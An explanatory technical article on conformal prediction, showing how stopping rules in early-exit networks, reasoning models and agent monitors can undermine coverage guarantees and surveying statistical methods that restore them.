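# Conformal guarantees for AI systems that stop early

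## Conformal prediction and early stopping

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to turn a model's scores into sets that contain the true answer at a chosen rate. An image classifier normally returns one label for a photograph. With conformal prediction it returns a set of plausible labels, and the user can ask for sets that contain the right label 90% of the time. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed the method in the late 1990s. It assumes nothing about how the model works or how good it is, and the chosen rate holds with twenty labelled examples as well as with twenty thousand.

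Standard conformal theory is designed for a model that runs to the end before producing an output. Many AI systems now check partway through a run and halt if the answer already looks good enough or the run already looks bad enough. The stopping point then depends on the data, so a guarantee that assumes a fixed stopping point may not hold.

### How split conformal prediction works

The most common version is split conformal prediction, which dates from 2002. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the general form. It starts from a model that somebody has already trained and takes four steps:

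1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is large when the answer y fits the input x badly. For a classifier, one common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to label y.
2. Take a calibration set, meaning n labelled examples that the developer keeps out of training and uses only to set the threshold. Compute the score of the true answer on each one.
3. Choose an error rate α, compute k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ (the brackets mean "round up"), and take the k-th smallest calibration score as the threshold.
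4. For a new input, return every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose n = 19 and α = 0.1. Then (n+1)(1−α) = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so k = 18 and the threshold is the second-largest of the 19 scores. Suppose also that the two largest scores are 0.93 and 0.80, from photographs where the model gave the true label probabilities of 7% and 20%. The threshold is then 0.80, and the prediction set for a new photograph contains every label with a probability of at least 20%. If the model assigns 55% to "fox squirrel", 25% to "marten" and little to any other label, the set contains those two labels. It contains only one label if the model assigns that label 97%.

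The coverage of such a set, meaning the probability that it contains the true answer, is 90% if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. Exchangeability means that reordering the cases would not change their joint distribution. The new photograph's true label has a score too, although nobody can compute it until the label is known. With the 19 calibration scores, that makes 20. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places when the scores are sorted from smallest to largest. The set misses the true label only if the new score is above the threshold, which puts it in 19th or 20th place. The probability of a miss is therefore 2/20, so coverage is 18/20, or 90%.

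The same counting argument holds for any n. Without ties, coverage is exactly k/(n+1), which lies between 1−α and 1−α + 1/(n+1), and ties can only increase coverage.

The formula includes the "+1" because the new case also takes a place in the ordering, and omitting it lowers coverage noticeably in small samples. With 20 calibration examples, the obvious 90% cut-off is the 18th score, which gives coverage of 18/21, about 86%. The formula uses the 19th score instead, which gives 19/21, a little over 90%. With eight examples or fewer and α = 0.1, k is n+1. No such score exists, so the convention is to set the threshold to infinity and return every possible answer, which keeps the guarantee but gives the user no information.

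The conformal guarantee depends on exchangeability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, so exchangeability does not require independence. It can still fail in ordinary use, for example when a developer calibrates a system on last year's exam questions and deploys it on a harder exam.

The developer also has to choose the score before using the calibration labels. In an exercise from Angelopoulos and colleagues, someone calibrates two models and then keeps whichever has the lower error on the same calibration set. The chosen model's prediction sets lose the coverage guarantee that each model's sets had on their own.

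### Why the model's confidence can be wrong

The rank argument uses only the order of the scores, so applying the same increasing function to every score leaves the procedure's sets unchanged. The 90% guarantee therefore holds even if the model is wildly overconfident. Its confidence need not be "calibrated" in the other common sense of the word, where answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

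The coverage guarantee holds even when the scores are uninformative, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) concede sounds too good to be true in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. The quality of the scores instead affects the size of the sets. If the scores correctly rank inputs by how badly the model errs on them, easy inputs get small sets and hard inputs get large ones. If the scores are random noise, each set is a random sample of the labels, just large enough to include the true label at the required rate.

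A predictor can ignore its input and return every label with probability 90% and an empty set otherwise. Its coverage is exactly 90%, but its output is worthless. Showing that a guarantee holds and showing that it is useful therefore require separate evidence.

### What "marginal" leaves out

Split conformal prediction provides a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over all cases, not for each kind of case. The average is taken over both the calibration sample and the test cases, so it can hide poor coverage for a particular calibration sample or a particular kind of case.

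The 90% coverage in the worked example is an average over all the calibration sets of 19 photographs that the developer might have collected. Coverage on future photographs varies from one set to another. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, if the cases are independent and the scores have no ties, this coverage follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution, which has a mean of 90%. About 42% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and about 8% give coverage below 80%. A developer who calibrates once and then deploys for a year keeps the coverage from that one set all year.

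More calibration data helps, and Angelopoulos and Bates recommend roughly 1,000 examples, with which coverage typically falls between 88% and 92%. Alternatively, the developer can use a slightly stricter error rate, chosen so that only a small, stated share of calibration sets would give coverage below the target.

Coverage is also averaged over inputs. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B, and the prediction sets always contain the truth for A and never for B. Marginal coverage is then 90%, as promised. For a model that answers mathematics questions, A might be routine algebra and B the olympiad problems the model was bought to solve.

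A simple remedy for a few known groups is to compute a separate threshold for each from that group's own calibration examples. This remedy cannot be extended to individual inputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when inputs vary continuously and the answer is a number, any method that guarantees coverage at every input, whatever the data distribution, must return sets of infinite expected length.

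### Stopping rules and the systems that use them

A stopping rule uses the data so far to decide whether to halt now. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the stopping time τ as a random whole number such that, at every time t, the information available determines whether τ ≤ t.

The rules "stop after five steps" and "stop at the first step where confidence reaches λ" both meet this requirement. The second can be written as τ = min{t ≥ 1 : s_t ≥ λ}, where s_t is the confidence at step t. "Stop at the step where confidence peaks" does not meet it, because identifying the peak requires knowing the confidence at later steps.

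The early-exit network is the oldest of the systems covered here. It has extra output heads on its intermediate layers, so it can return an answer for an easy input without computing the remaining layers. In *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit*, Habib and Shihab (2026) use an image classifier with 24 such heads, one after each block. Each head can produce a conformal set, and a natural rule is to return the first set small enough to act on.

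Some users worry that the early prediction set will omit the true label, and others that the early answer will differ from the full network's. These are different errors because the full network can also be wrong, so a bound on one does not bound the other.

The same issue arises with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer and often continue well after they could have answered correctly. To shorten the reasoning, a developer can interrupt it, prompt the model for a trial answer, and check whether that answer looks reliable enough. If it does, the model returns it. Otherwise, the model resumes reasoning.

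Methods differ mainly in how they judge whether an answer is "secure". *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025), an empirical comparison, describes Dynasor-CoT, which inserts a sentence saying that the model has suddenly found the solution and ends the reasoning once successive trial answers agree. The survey *Don't Overthink It* (2025) describes DEER, which relies on the model's confidence in the trial answer. One can also skip the trial answer and train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations.

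Early stopping attracts interest because it can save many tokens. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), stopping when a probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, and retained 97% of the original performance. In *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, Razaviyayn and Feizi (2026) tracked how confidence in the trial answers changes over time and cut token use by 25–50%. They also found that confidence behaves less reliably on runs that end in a wrong answer, which is a problem because a confident early stop would do harm on those runs.

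The risk in stopping a reasoning model early is a premature exit, where the model stops on a wrong answer that further reasoning would have corrected. *LYNX* (2025) targets this error with split conformal prediction. The method allows stopping only at natural cues in the text, such as "hmm" and "wait", and calibrates a probe's scores at those points.

Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, add a second threshold for abandoning a question when confidence is not rising fast enough. This saves tokens on questions the model is unlikely to solve, but risks abandoning some it would have solved. Wang and colleagues call the decision to stop reasoning conceptually identical to the choice of exit in an early-exit network, with reasoning steps in place of layers. The parallel is good, although a network has a fixed number of layers and a chain of thought can run to almost any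 length.

An agent monitor stops for the opposite reason. An agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task through a sequence of actions such as running code or calling other software. A trajectory is the full sequence of actions on one task, or the full sequence of steps in a chain of thought. A verifier is a second model that scores each step of a trajectory for likely success or safety.

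*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) builds a monitor on top of such a verifier. After every action, the monitor converts the scores so far into a measure of the evidence that the task will fail, and it halts the agent once that measure crosses a threshold. Stopping here means rejecting the run, whereas stopping an early-exit network means accepting its current answer.

The monitor can err by halting a run that would have succeeded (a false alarm) or by letting a bad run continue to the end (a missed detection). Which error is worse depends on the application. A company whose agents mostly succeed will mind false alarms more, because they discard good work it has paid for, while a hospital that lets an agent act on its systems has more to fear from missed detections. Sadhuka and colleagues concentrate on false alarms, and note that swapping the two hypotheses in their test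 can control missed detections instead.

They also warn that well-calibrated verifier scores alone don't guarantee that false alarms stay below any stated rate, because the monitor checks after every action and the number of actions isn't known in advance.

Statisticians have worried about this kind of repeated checking since the 1940s, when they noticed experimenters collecting data until a result became significant. Ramdas and colleagues cite an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. Conformal prediction has a similar weakness. Habib and Shihab point out that coverage at each fixed layer of a network does not generally carry over to the layer at which the network stops.

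This section covers whether a system that uses the data to decide when to stop can still have a stated error rate. If so, it also matters which error that rate measures, and whether the system saves enough computation or catches enough failures to be worth running. The section starts with proofs, which establish when a rate holds, and then turns to experiments, which are needed to measure how much computation a given model saves and how many bad runs a given verifier catches.

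## Why stopping on confidence can break the guarantee

An early-exit network can have 95% coverage at every exit and still return a wrong set for every input, if the choice of exit depends on the input. Habib and Shihab prove this with an example small enough to check by hand.

### A counterexample with L exits

The network has L exits and chooses between two labels, 0 and 1. The true label is always 1. Each input includes a random number U, uniform between 0 and 1. Each exit has its own slice of that range, of length α, and the slices don't overlap (so Lα can be at most 1). If U falls in an exit's slice, that exit returns the set {0}, which is wrong. Otherwise it returns {0, 1}, which contains the true label but is uninformative.

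Each exit is wrong only on its own slice, so each has coverage 1−α. A natural stopping rule goes through the exits in order and returns the first set that contains a single answer, or the last exit's set if no exit gives one. Any input whose U falls in one of the L slices stops at the exit that returns {0}. All other inputs run to the end and get {0, 1}. The rule is therefore wrong with probability Lα, and coverage falls to 1−Lα.

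With α = 0.05 and four exits, the slices run from 0 to 0.05, from 0.05 to 0.10, and so on up to 0.20. An input with U = 0.12 gets {0, 1} from the first two exits and {0} from the third, where the rule stops with the wrong answer. For every U below 0.20, the rule stops with the wrong answer at one of the four exits, so coverage is 80%. With 20 exits, the slices fill the whole range and coverage is zero, although each exit on its own still has 95% coverage.

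Split conformal prediction can produce sets like these. Suppose each exit assigns each label a probability of 50% on most inputs, but assigns label 0 a probability of 95% on its own slice of slightly under 5% of inputs. If the score is 1 minus the probability, the true label scores 0.5 on just over 95% of inputs. With enough calibration examples, the threshold for 95% coverage is therefore 0.5. The exit's prediction set then contains both labels outside its slice and only label 0 inside it.

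### How the rule collects confident errors

In the counterexample, every set with one answer is wrong. The 95% coverage at each exit comes entirely from the sets with two answers, which always contain the correct one. The stopping rule skips those sets and returns the ones with a single answer.

Most single-answer sets from a real network are right, but stopping on them can still lower coverage. Coverage at a fixed exit is an average over inputs on which the network is confident and inputs on which it is unsure. A rule that waits for confidence drops the unsure predictions from that average where possible, and every further exit adds another chance of a confident error. On real language networks, Habib and Shihab measured average coverage of 81.4% against a target of 90%.

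The rank argument behind split conformal prediction fails for the same reason. The threshold at the third exit comes from all the calibration examples, including those on which the network would have stopped at the first exit or continued to the fourth. A new input stops at the third exit because the network's confidence was high enough there and not earlier, so it is no longer exchangeable with the full calibration set.

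The rule uses only U and the sizes of the sets, not labels. It can still break the guarantee because set size is informative about error. In a two-label problem, a set with both labels is never wrong, so a rule that favors small sets favors the sets that can be wrong.

Calibrating all the exits on the same examples doesn't help. It makes their errors dependent but doesn't make all the sets correct at once. Using a running intersection, where an answer is kept only if every exit so far has included it, doesn't help either. In the counterexample, the intersection over all L exits is {0} whenever U falls in any slice, so its coverage is 1−Lα even if the network always runs to the end.

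### Choosing among valid sets

Early exit is one case of a more general problem. In *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets*, Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025) consider a user who has K conformal predictors, each with coverage 1−α, and takes the smallest set for each input. In their worst case, one predictor, chosen at random for each input, returns an empty set, and the others return every possible answer. Each predictor misses the correct answer with probability only 1/K, but the user always takes the empty set and so always misses it.

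Because errors arranged this neatly may be unlikely, Hegazy and colleagues also consider predictors whose errors are independent. Each returns the empty set with probability α and every possible answer otherwise. The smallest set contains the truth only if no predictor returned an empty set, which has probability (1−α)^K. The table gives the coverage of the selected set at α = 0.05 for three patterns of error. In all three, an exit that errs returns a small wrong set, and any other exit returns every possible answer.

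| Number of exits | All exits err on the same inputs | Exits err independently | Exits err on different inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | 95% | 81% | 80% |
| 10 | 95% | 60% | 50% |
| 20 | 95% | 36% | 0% |

With four exits, independent errors reduce coverage almost as much as the worst case does. The exits of a real network share most of their layers, so their errors probably overlap a lot, but the coverage guarantee doesn't ensure this.

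Hegazy and colleagues also prove a bound that depends on how strongly the input affects the selection. They compare the selection rule with a reference choice whose probabilities don't depend on the sets' sizes. If the reference makes a given choice with probability p, the rule must make that choice with probability at most e^η·p + τ, whatever the sizes are. The selected set then misses with probability at most α·e^η + τ.

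If η and τ are both zero, the rule ignores the set sizes and the error rate stays at α. If e^η = 2 and τ = 0, the rule can at most double any predictor's chance of selection, and so at most double the error rate. A rule that always takes the smallest set may select a predictor with probability 1 when a uniform reference would select it with probability 1/K. That requires e^η = K, and the bound becomes Kα.

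A rule that stops at the first single-answer set is at this last extreme, so its bound is Lα. At α = 0.05, the bound reaches 1 at 20 checks and is uninformative from then on. A chain of thought can easily contain that many possible stopping points.

### Coverage among the inputs that stop early

A user who receives a single answer may care more about how often single answers are right than about coverage over all inputs. In the counterexample with only one exit, overall coverage is the guaranteed 95%, but every single-answer set is wrong.

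*Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) studies coverage among cases selected after seeing the data. It cites a drug-discovery analysis in which a compound counted as promising if its prediction set contained only the label "active". The stated error rate was 1%, but more than 30% of these sets were wrong.

Both figures can be true at once. The 1% guarantee limits the share of all compounds that are both selected and wrong. If 3% of compounds look promising and are selected, a third of those can be wrong without exceeding the 1% limit. In general, the error rate among selected cases can be as high as α divided by the share selected, so it can be highest when few cases are selected.

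The Lα in the counterexample comes from the same accounting. Each exit is wrong on at most a share α of all inputs, so at most a share α can stop there with an error. Adding this bound over the L exits gives Lα.

Selection can lower or raise coverage. On HIV screening data with 41,127 compounds, Jin and Ren selected the compounds with the highest or the lowest predicted activity. With one common conformal score, the standard sets had coverage below the target for the lowest group and above it for the highest. A different score reversed the pattern. In a separate test on the length of intensive-care stays, they selected patients whose prediction intervals were at most five days wide, and found that coverage could fall below its target. That test is closest to early stopping because it uses a narrow interval as a sign of confidence.

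If coverage held at every individual input and the cases were independent, stopping rules that depend only on the input would not break the guarantee. But as the previous section explained, no method can guarantee coverage at every input for arbitrary data without returning sets too large to be useful.

### Two faults that resemble it

A system can also lose its guarantee if someone chooses the error rate after seeing the results, or tunes the stopping rule on the labels later used for calibration. These two faults and choosing the exit based on the test case all have different causes, and fixing one does not fix the others. People often confuse the three because all are forms of selection.

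*Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (Sarkar and Kuchibhotla, 2023) describes an analyst who computes 95% sets for a two-class problem, finds that most of them contain both classes, and switches to 80% sets. The standard 80% guarantee applies only if the analyst fixed that rate without looking at the data. The analyst estimates a separate threshold for each rate from the calibration sample, and some of these estimates will be too low by chance. Searching across rates for small sets makes the analyst more likely to choose a rate whose threshold is too low.

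Plenty of calibration data limits the damage from this kind of search. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla use a standard inequality that bounds the shortfall at every rate at once. It implies that for at least 90% of calibration samples of 1,000 independent examples, true coverage is no more than about 4 percentage points below the stated rate, whichever rate the analyst picks.

Suppose a system chooses the coverage rate separately for each question, returning the 95% set if it contains only one answer and the 80% set otherwise. If both sets use the same scores and calibration examples, the 95% set always contains the 80% set, so the system's output still has at least 80% coverage overall. But the answers it labels "95%" are not guaranteed 95% coverage, because they were selected because their sets contained only one answer, and they could all be wrong.

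The previous section's example of keeping the better of two calibrated models goes wrong because it uses the calibration labels for tuning. In *Finite-sample Efficient Conformal Prediction*, Yang and Kuchibhotla (2021) call keeping the model with the smallest sets "a form of cherry-picking". A developer could make the same mistake with early stopping by trying 200 combinations of probe and exit schedule on 600 labelled problems, keeping the one that saves the most tokens, and then calibrating it on the same 600 problems.

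Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024) explain in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* that the choice of model depends on the scores of the calibration examples but not on the score of the new case. The chosen model therefore tends to look better on the calibration examples than it will on the new case, so the threshold is too low.

One simulation used 200 regression models, each with a random tenth of the available features, and a coverage target of 90%. Keeping the model with the narrowest intervals gave coverage of 80.0% with 50 calibration examples, 82.3% with 100 and 87.9% with 600. The number of models had a weaker effect. With 100 calibration examples, coverage was 88.3% when choosing between two models and 81.5% when choosing among 1,600.

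On a dataset of protein structures, with 400 models and 500 calibration examples, Liang and colleagues found a smaller drop in coverage, to 88.1%. The selected intervals averaged 13.56 in width, compared with 14.01 for the best single model without selection, but part of that apparent improvement came from undercoverage.

These losses scale differently from the loss in the counterexample. Yang and Kuchibhotla prove a bound on the loss from tuning that grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of models and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of calibration examples. For 200 models and 600 examples, the bound is about 8 percentage points, while the loss in the simulation was about 2. The loss in the counterexample can grow in direct proportion to the number of exits. It doesn't depend on n, because every exit already has exactly the intended coverage.

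Using separate labels for tuning and calibration removes the tuning fault but leaves fewer examples for each. The rule can still select confident errors on new inputs, so the error rate can still reach Lα.

### When stopping does no harm

Stopping early doesn't break the guarantee if every input stops at the same exit and the developer chose that exit without using the calibration labels. A network that always stops at layer 12 has the coverage of layer 12, and a reasoning model that always stops after 2,000 tokens can be calibrated at that point. The model's answers may be worse than after 10,000 tokens, which could make the sets larger, but coverage still holds.

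The exit layer can also be chosen at random, as long as the choice is independent of the case and the calibration data. If a coin flip decides whether each input stops at layer 6 or layer 12, overall coverage is the average of the coverage at the two layers. Both are at least 1−α, so the average is too.

Server load could decide when to stop early, in place of a coin flip. An operator might use early exits when the servers are busy and run the full network otherwise. This preserves the guarantee if the load is unrelated to the questions. If customers send their hardest questions at the busiest times, the exit is no longer independent of the question, even though the stopping rule never looks at the input.

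A stopping rule can even depend on the input if every set it might return contains a common set with coverage of at least 1−α. The returned set then contains the true answer whenever the common set does, wherever the rule stops. Calibrating each exit separately does not generally provide such a set.

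## Calibrating the whole path or the whole stopped system

The simplest way to restore the guarantee is to treat the stopping rule as part of the model. The developer fixes the rule in advance, runs the complete system on every calibration example, and records the true answer's score when the system stops. The developer then computes the threshold from these scores in the usual way.

### Freezing the stopping rule

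One example may stop at layer 3 and another at layer 20, but the same fixed procedure turns each into a score. If the examples are exchangeable, their scores are too, so the rank argument still holds. *Active Spiking Perception* (2026) applies this to a network that recognizes 3D shapes and proves that no correction is needed for the number of possible stopping points, because each example has only one score.

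Suppose the developer of the four-exit network from the previous section freezes the rule "stop at the first exit that gives some label at least 90%, or else at the last exit". Nearly 20% of inputs stop at an exit that gives the true label a probability of 5%, so their score is 0.95. All other inputs score 0.5. With enough calibration examples, the threshold for 95% coverage is 0.95 instead of 0.5, and every set contains both labels. This restores coverage, but the sets are useless because the network's confidence was unreliable to begin with.

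The stopping rule can use the input, the model's outputs and random numbers, but not the true label, which nobody has in deployment. Calibration and deployment must also use the same rule. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, proves this version of the guarantee for a system that asks a model the same question repeatedly and ranks the answers by frequency. If a developer draws 20 answers to every calibration question but stops sampling early in deployment, the ranks come from two different procedures and the proof no longer applies. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) extends the argument to loops in which one component proposes answers and another checks them, and counts each complete run as one case.

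Any change to the stopping rule requires recalibration. If the developer calibrates the four-exit network with the rule "always run to the last exit" but then stops at the first confident exit, coverage is again only about 80%. Coverage can also fall, by a smaller amount, if the developer changes the confidence cut-off, the token limit or the number of tokens between checks. Recalibration takes little work if the developer has stored complete calibration runs, because the developer can replay a new rule on them. But replaying 200 rules on the same labels and keeping the best one is the tuning fault described earlier.

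Some stopping rules, such as "stop when the set contains one answer", need a threshold before calibration because the set depends on it. *Uncertainty-aware Feedback Loop Diagnosis* (2026), a paper on classifying defects in semiconductor wafers, handles this with two groups of labelled wafers. It uses the first group's scores at the final time step to set preliminary thresholds, and these thresholds fix the stopping rule. It then uses the second group's scores at the resulting stopping times to calibrate new thresholds. The guarantee holds only if the preliminary thresholds continue to decide when to stop. Using the new thresholds for this would change the stopping times, and the calibration would no longer match them.

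Hegazy and colleagues propose a version for exits whose scores are on different scales. It replaces each calibration example's score with its rank at the exit that the frozen rule picks, and the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of these ranks sets the threshold at every exit. Their theorem states that coverage is at least 1−α, but coverage can fall slightly short because the ranks are computed without the new case.

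Suppose there are 19 calibration examples, two exits and a target of 85%. Inputs come in two equally common types. Type A always scores worse than type B at the first exit and better at the second, and the rule stops each type at the exit where it scores worse. Coverage is only 80%. Using the next rank up removes the shortfall. With K exits and n calibration examples, the shortfall is at most (K−1)/(n+1), so it hardly matters with a thousand examples.

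### One threshold for the whole path

A frozen rule is inconvenient if the operator wants the system to stop earlier on busy days. Habib and Shihab avoid the problem by calibrating the whole path through the network, so that the guarantee holds wherever the system stops.

Their method keeps a running maximum of each candidate answer's score, which is the worst score the answer has received so far. If r_j(x, y) is the score of answer y at exit j, the running maximum at exit ℓ is

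A_ℓ(x, y) = max{r_1(x, y), …, r_ℓ(x, y)}.

For each calibration example, the developer computes the true answer's maximum score over all L exits. The k-th smallest of these maxima, with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, is the threshold q used at every exit. At exit ℓ, the prediction set C_ℓ contains every answer whose maximum score over exits 1 through ℓ is at most q.

The same fixed function computes the true answer's maximum score over all L exits for every case, so these maxima are exchangeable, and the final set C_L contains the true answer with probability at least 1−α. A running maximum never falls, so every answer in C_L is also in the set at each earlier exit. The set at whichever exit the system stops therefore contains the true answer whenever C_L does.

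Suppose a network has three exits and three candidate answers, the score is 1 minus the probability, and calibration gave q = 0.80.

| Answer | Score at exit 1 | Score at exit 2 | Score at exit 3 | Running maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.55, 0.70, 0.92 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.75, 0.85, 0.85 |

The sets are {A, B, C} at the first exit, {A, B} at the second and {A} at the third. C's score falls below 0.80 at the third exit, but C stays out of the set because its running maximum is 0.85. A user who can act on two answers stops at the second exit, and a user who needs one answer continues to the third.

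If the true answer is A, both users get a set that contains it. If it is B, only the user who stopped early does, so stopping early can raise coverage above the target. If it is C, neither set contains it. The calibration already allows for such cases, because it counts an example as an error if the true answer's score exceeds q at any exit.

These sets are also running intersections, since an answer has to pass the threshold at every exit so far. Unlike the running intersection in the previous section, they use the same threshold at every exit, set from the worst score on the whole path. This keeps the probability of an error at one or more exits within α.

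### What can change after calibration

The proof requires only that the returned set contain C_L. The operator can therefore change the stopping rule after calibration, for example by accepting larger sets when the servers are busy or by continuing at random on some inputs. Habib and Shihab allow any rule that doesn't use the new case's label. A developer could also tune the rule on the calibration labels, because the returned set contains C_L whichever exit the rule chooses.

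The scores, the model and the list of exits must be the same as during calibration. An added exit could give the true answer a worse score than the threshold allows. Removing an exit can't lower coverage, because the maximum over fewer scores is never larger, but it leaves the old threshold higher than necessary.

This flexibility can make the prediction sets larger. A frozen system is calibrated only on the score at its stopping point, whereas the running maximum includes every bad early score, even at exits where the system would have continued. One unreliable early exit can therefore raise q, which enlarges all the sets.

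Habib and Shihab bound how far q can exceed the threshold calibrated on the last exit alone. Suppose the true answer's worst early score exceeds its final score by more than t in only m calibration examples. Then q exceeds the last-exit threshold by at most t plus the gap between the k-th and (k+m)-th smallest final scores. The bound requires k + m ≤ n, so with 1,000 examples and α = 0.1, it applies only if at most 99 examples have such a large excess.

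The guarantee is still marginal, so single-answer sets can be wrong more often than α.

### Bounding the chance of ever halting

The same use of a maximum can control false alarms. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) want to stop a model from reasoning at length about questions that have no answer, such as a mathematics problem with a missing number. They also want to limit how often the system halts on well-posed questions, which contain enough information to answer.

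The "maxwise" rule uses a list of 102 phrases that express uncertainty, such as "impossible to determine". Every 250 tokens, it divides the number of these phrases so far by the number of tokens so far. For calibration, the developer runs the model to the end on well-posed questions and records the largest ratio in each trajectory. The threshold is the k-th smallest of these maxima, and the system halts a new trajectory the first time its ratio exceeds it.

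A trajectory crosses the threshold at some check if and only if its maximum over the full run exceeds the threshold. If the new question is well-posed and exchangeable with the calibration questions, the probability of a crossing is at most α. The proof doesn't depend on the number of checks, and the developer needs no examples of unanswerable questions, which are hard to collect because users can leave out information in many ways. But the result bounds only the false alarm rate. It doesn't ensure that the rule stops the model on any unanswerable questions, or that the model's answers to the other questions are right.

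Xie and colleagues also test a rule that treats the uncertainty phrases as random arrivals and stops when they come too fast. It corrects for repeated checks by using a smaller error rate at each one, 1−(1−α)^(1/m) for m checks. With α = 5% and 20 checks, that is about 0.26% per check. The formula assumes the checks are independent, but each check recounts all the earlier phrases. The value of m also depends on a maximum length that is unknown in advance. Xie and colleagues therefore call this rule an approximation. The maxwise rule does not assume independent checks or a known maximum length.

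### Splitting the error rate between exits

A more familiar fix is to calibrate each of L exits at an error rate of α/L. The error probabilities of the L exits then add up to at most α, so the guarantee holds wherever the system stops. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (2026) proves this guarantee and the one for the maximum score for methods that track a changing quantity over time. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the same two options for halting an image generator, and a third that checks only at one fixed step.

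In the worst case from the previous section, where the exits err on different inputs, splitting α evenly across the L exits gives the 1−α coverage the user asked for. When all the exits err on the same inputs, coverage is 1−α/L, which is higher than the user asked for, and the sets are larger than they need to be.

Splitting also needs much more calibration data. An exit has a finite threshold only if n + 1 is at least L/α. With α = 0.1, a single threshold needs 9 examples, 12 exits need 119, and 24 exits need 239. A chain of thought with 200 possible stopping points needs 1,999. With fewer examples, the set at every exit contains all possible answers.

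On the other hand, each exit has its own threshold, so an unreliable early exit doesn't enlarge the later sets. The developer can also give some exits a larger share of α, as long as they don't use the calibration labels to choose the shares.

*COINS* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of the waste. Suppose there are 19 calibration examples, two exits and a target of 90%. To test a candidate answer, the method adds the new case, labelled with that answer, to the 19 examples. At the first exit, it removes the example with the highest score. At the second, it removes the highest-scoring of the remaining 19. It drops the candidate answer if the new case is one of the two examples removed. When the candidate is the true answer, all 20 examples are exchangeable, so the probability of dropping it is exactly 2/20.

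Splitting α equally would use the highest calibration score as the threshold at both exits, even if both scores came from the same example. Li and colleagues instead remove a different example at each exit, and they prove that their sets are never larger than those from the matching split of α. They also prove that removing examples this way can reproduce any nested sequence of sets that has the same guarantee and does not depend on the order of the calibration examples, including the running-maximum sets. The number of removals at each exit must be fixed in advance or learned from separate data.

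### Limiting how strongly the rule selects

The α/L correction guards against a rule that always picks the worst exit. Hegazy and colleagues reduce the correction by limiting how much the choice of exit can depend on the sets. By their bound from the previous section, if no exit is more than e^η times as likely to be chosen as it is under a fixed reference distribution, calibrating each set at error rate α/e^η restores coverage of 1−α.

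Their selection rule, MinSE, chooses among K sets at random, with the probabilities that give the smallest expected size within this limit. Suppose there are four sets, the reference is uniform and e^η = 2. Then no set can be chosen with probability above one half, so MinSE picks the smallest or second smallest set, each half the time, and every set needs an error rate of α/2. With e^η = 4, MinSE always picks the smallest set, but every set needs an error rate of α/4, which is the ordinary correction.

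MinSE in this form compares the sizes of all the sets, so the network would have to run to the end. An early-exit version must decide whether to stop before the later sets are computed. For four exits, the reference distribution could give the last exit a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. With e^η = 2, the system can then stop at each early exit with probability at most 1/3, and it can always continue to the last. An input whose first set is small enough stops there only a third of the time, which loses much of the saving in computation, and the same question can get different sets on different runs. The method's advantage is that it works for any collection of valid sets, however they were produced.

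### MiCP and its guarantee

*Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) splits the error budget across turns. Its method, MiCP, is for language models that answer over several turns and search for documents or use tools in between. At each turn, the model samples 15 answers, and the system groups equivalent ones. The system stops if the answers agree strongly enough. The final set contains every answer group found so far whose frequency exceeds a threshold. If the system reaches the last turn, the set also includes "Can't Answer".

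The stated guarantee is that, with probability at least 1−α, the set contains the correct answer if that answer would appear among the samples at any turn, and contains "Can't Answer" otherwise. This is weaker than ordinary coverage because a set of wrong answers plus "Can't Answer" can count as a success.

Stopping too early is an error on questions whose correct answer has not yet appeared. MiCP lets a share α_t of these questions stop at turn t, subject to

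Σ (1 − c_t) α_t ≤ (1 − c) α.

Here c_t is the share of still-running questions whose correct answer has appeared by turn t, and c is the share of all questions whose correct answer appears at any turn. If α = 10% and c = 60%, at most 4% of questions can stop before their correct answer appears. If c_t is 40% at the first turn and 50% at the second, the developer could choose α_t = 2.5% and 5%, which use up 1.5 and 2.5 percentage points of that 4%. A grid search on 300 separate questions sets the α_t values, which avoids the tuning fault.

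The guarantee would hold if c, every c_t and all the thresholds took their exact population values. At most a share (1−c)α of all questions would stop before their correct answer appeared. At most a share c would stop after it appeared, and the frequency threshold would miss the correct answer for a share α of those. The two kinds of error would together affect at most (1−c)α + cα = α of all questions.

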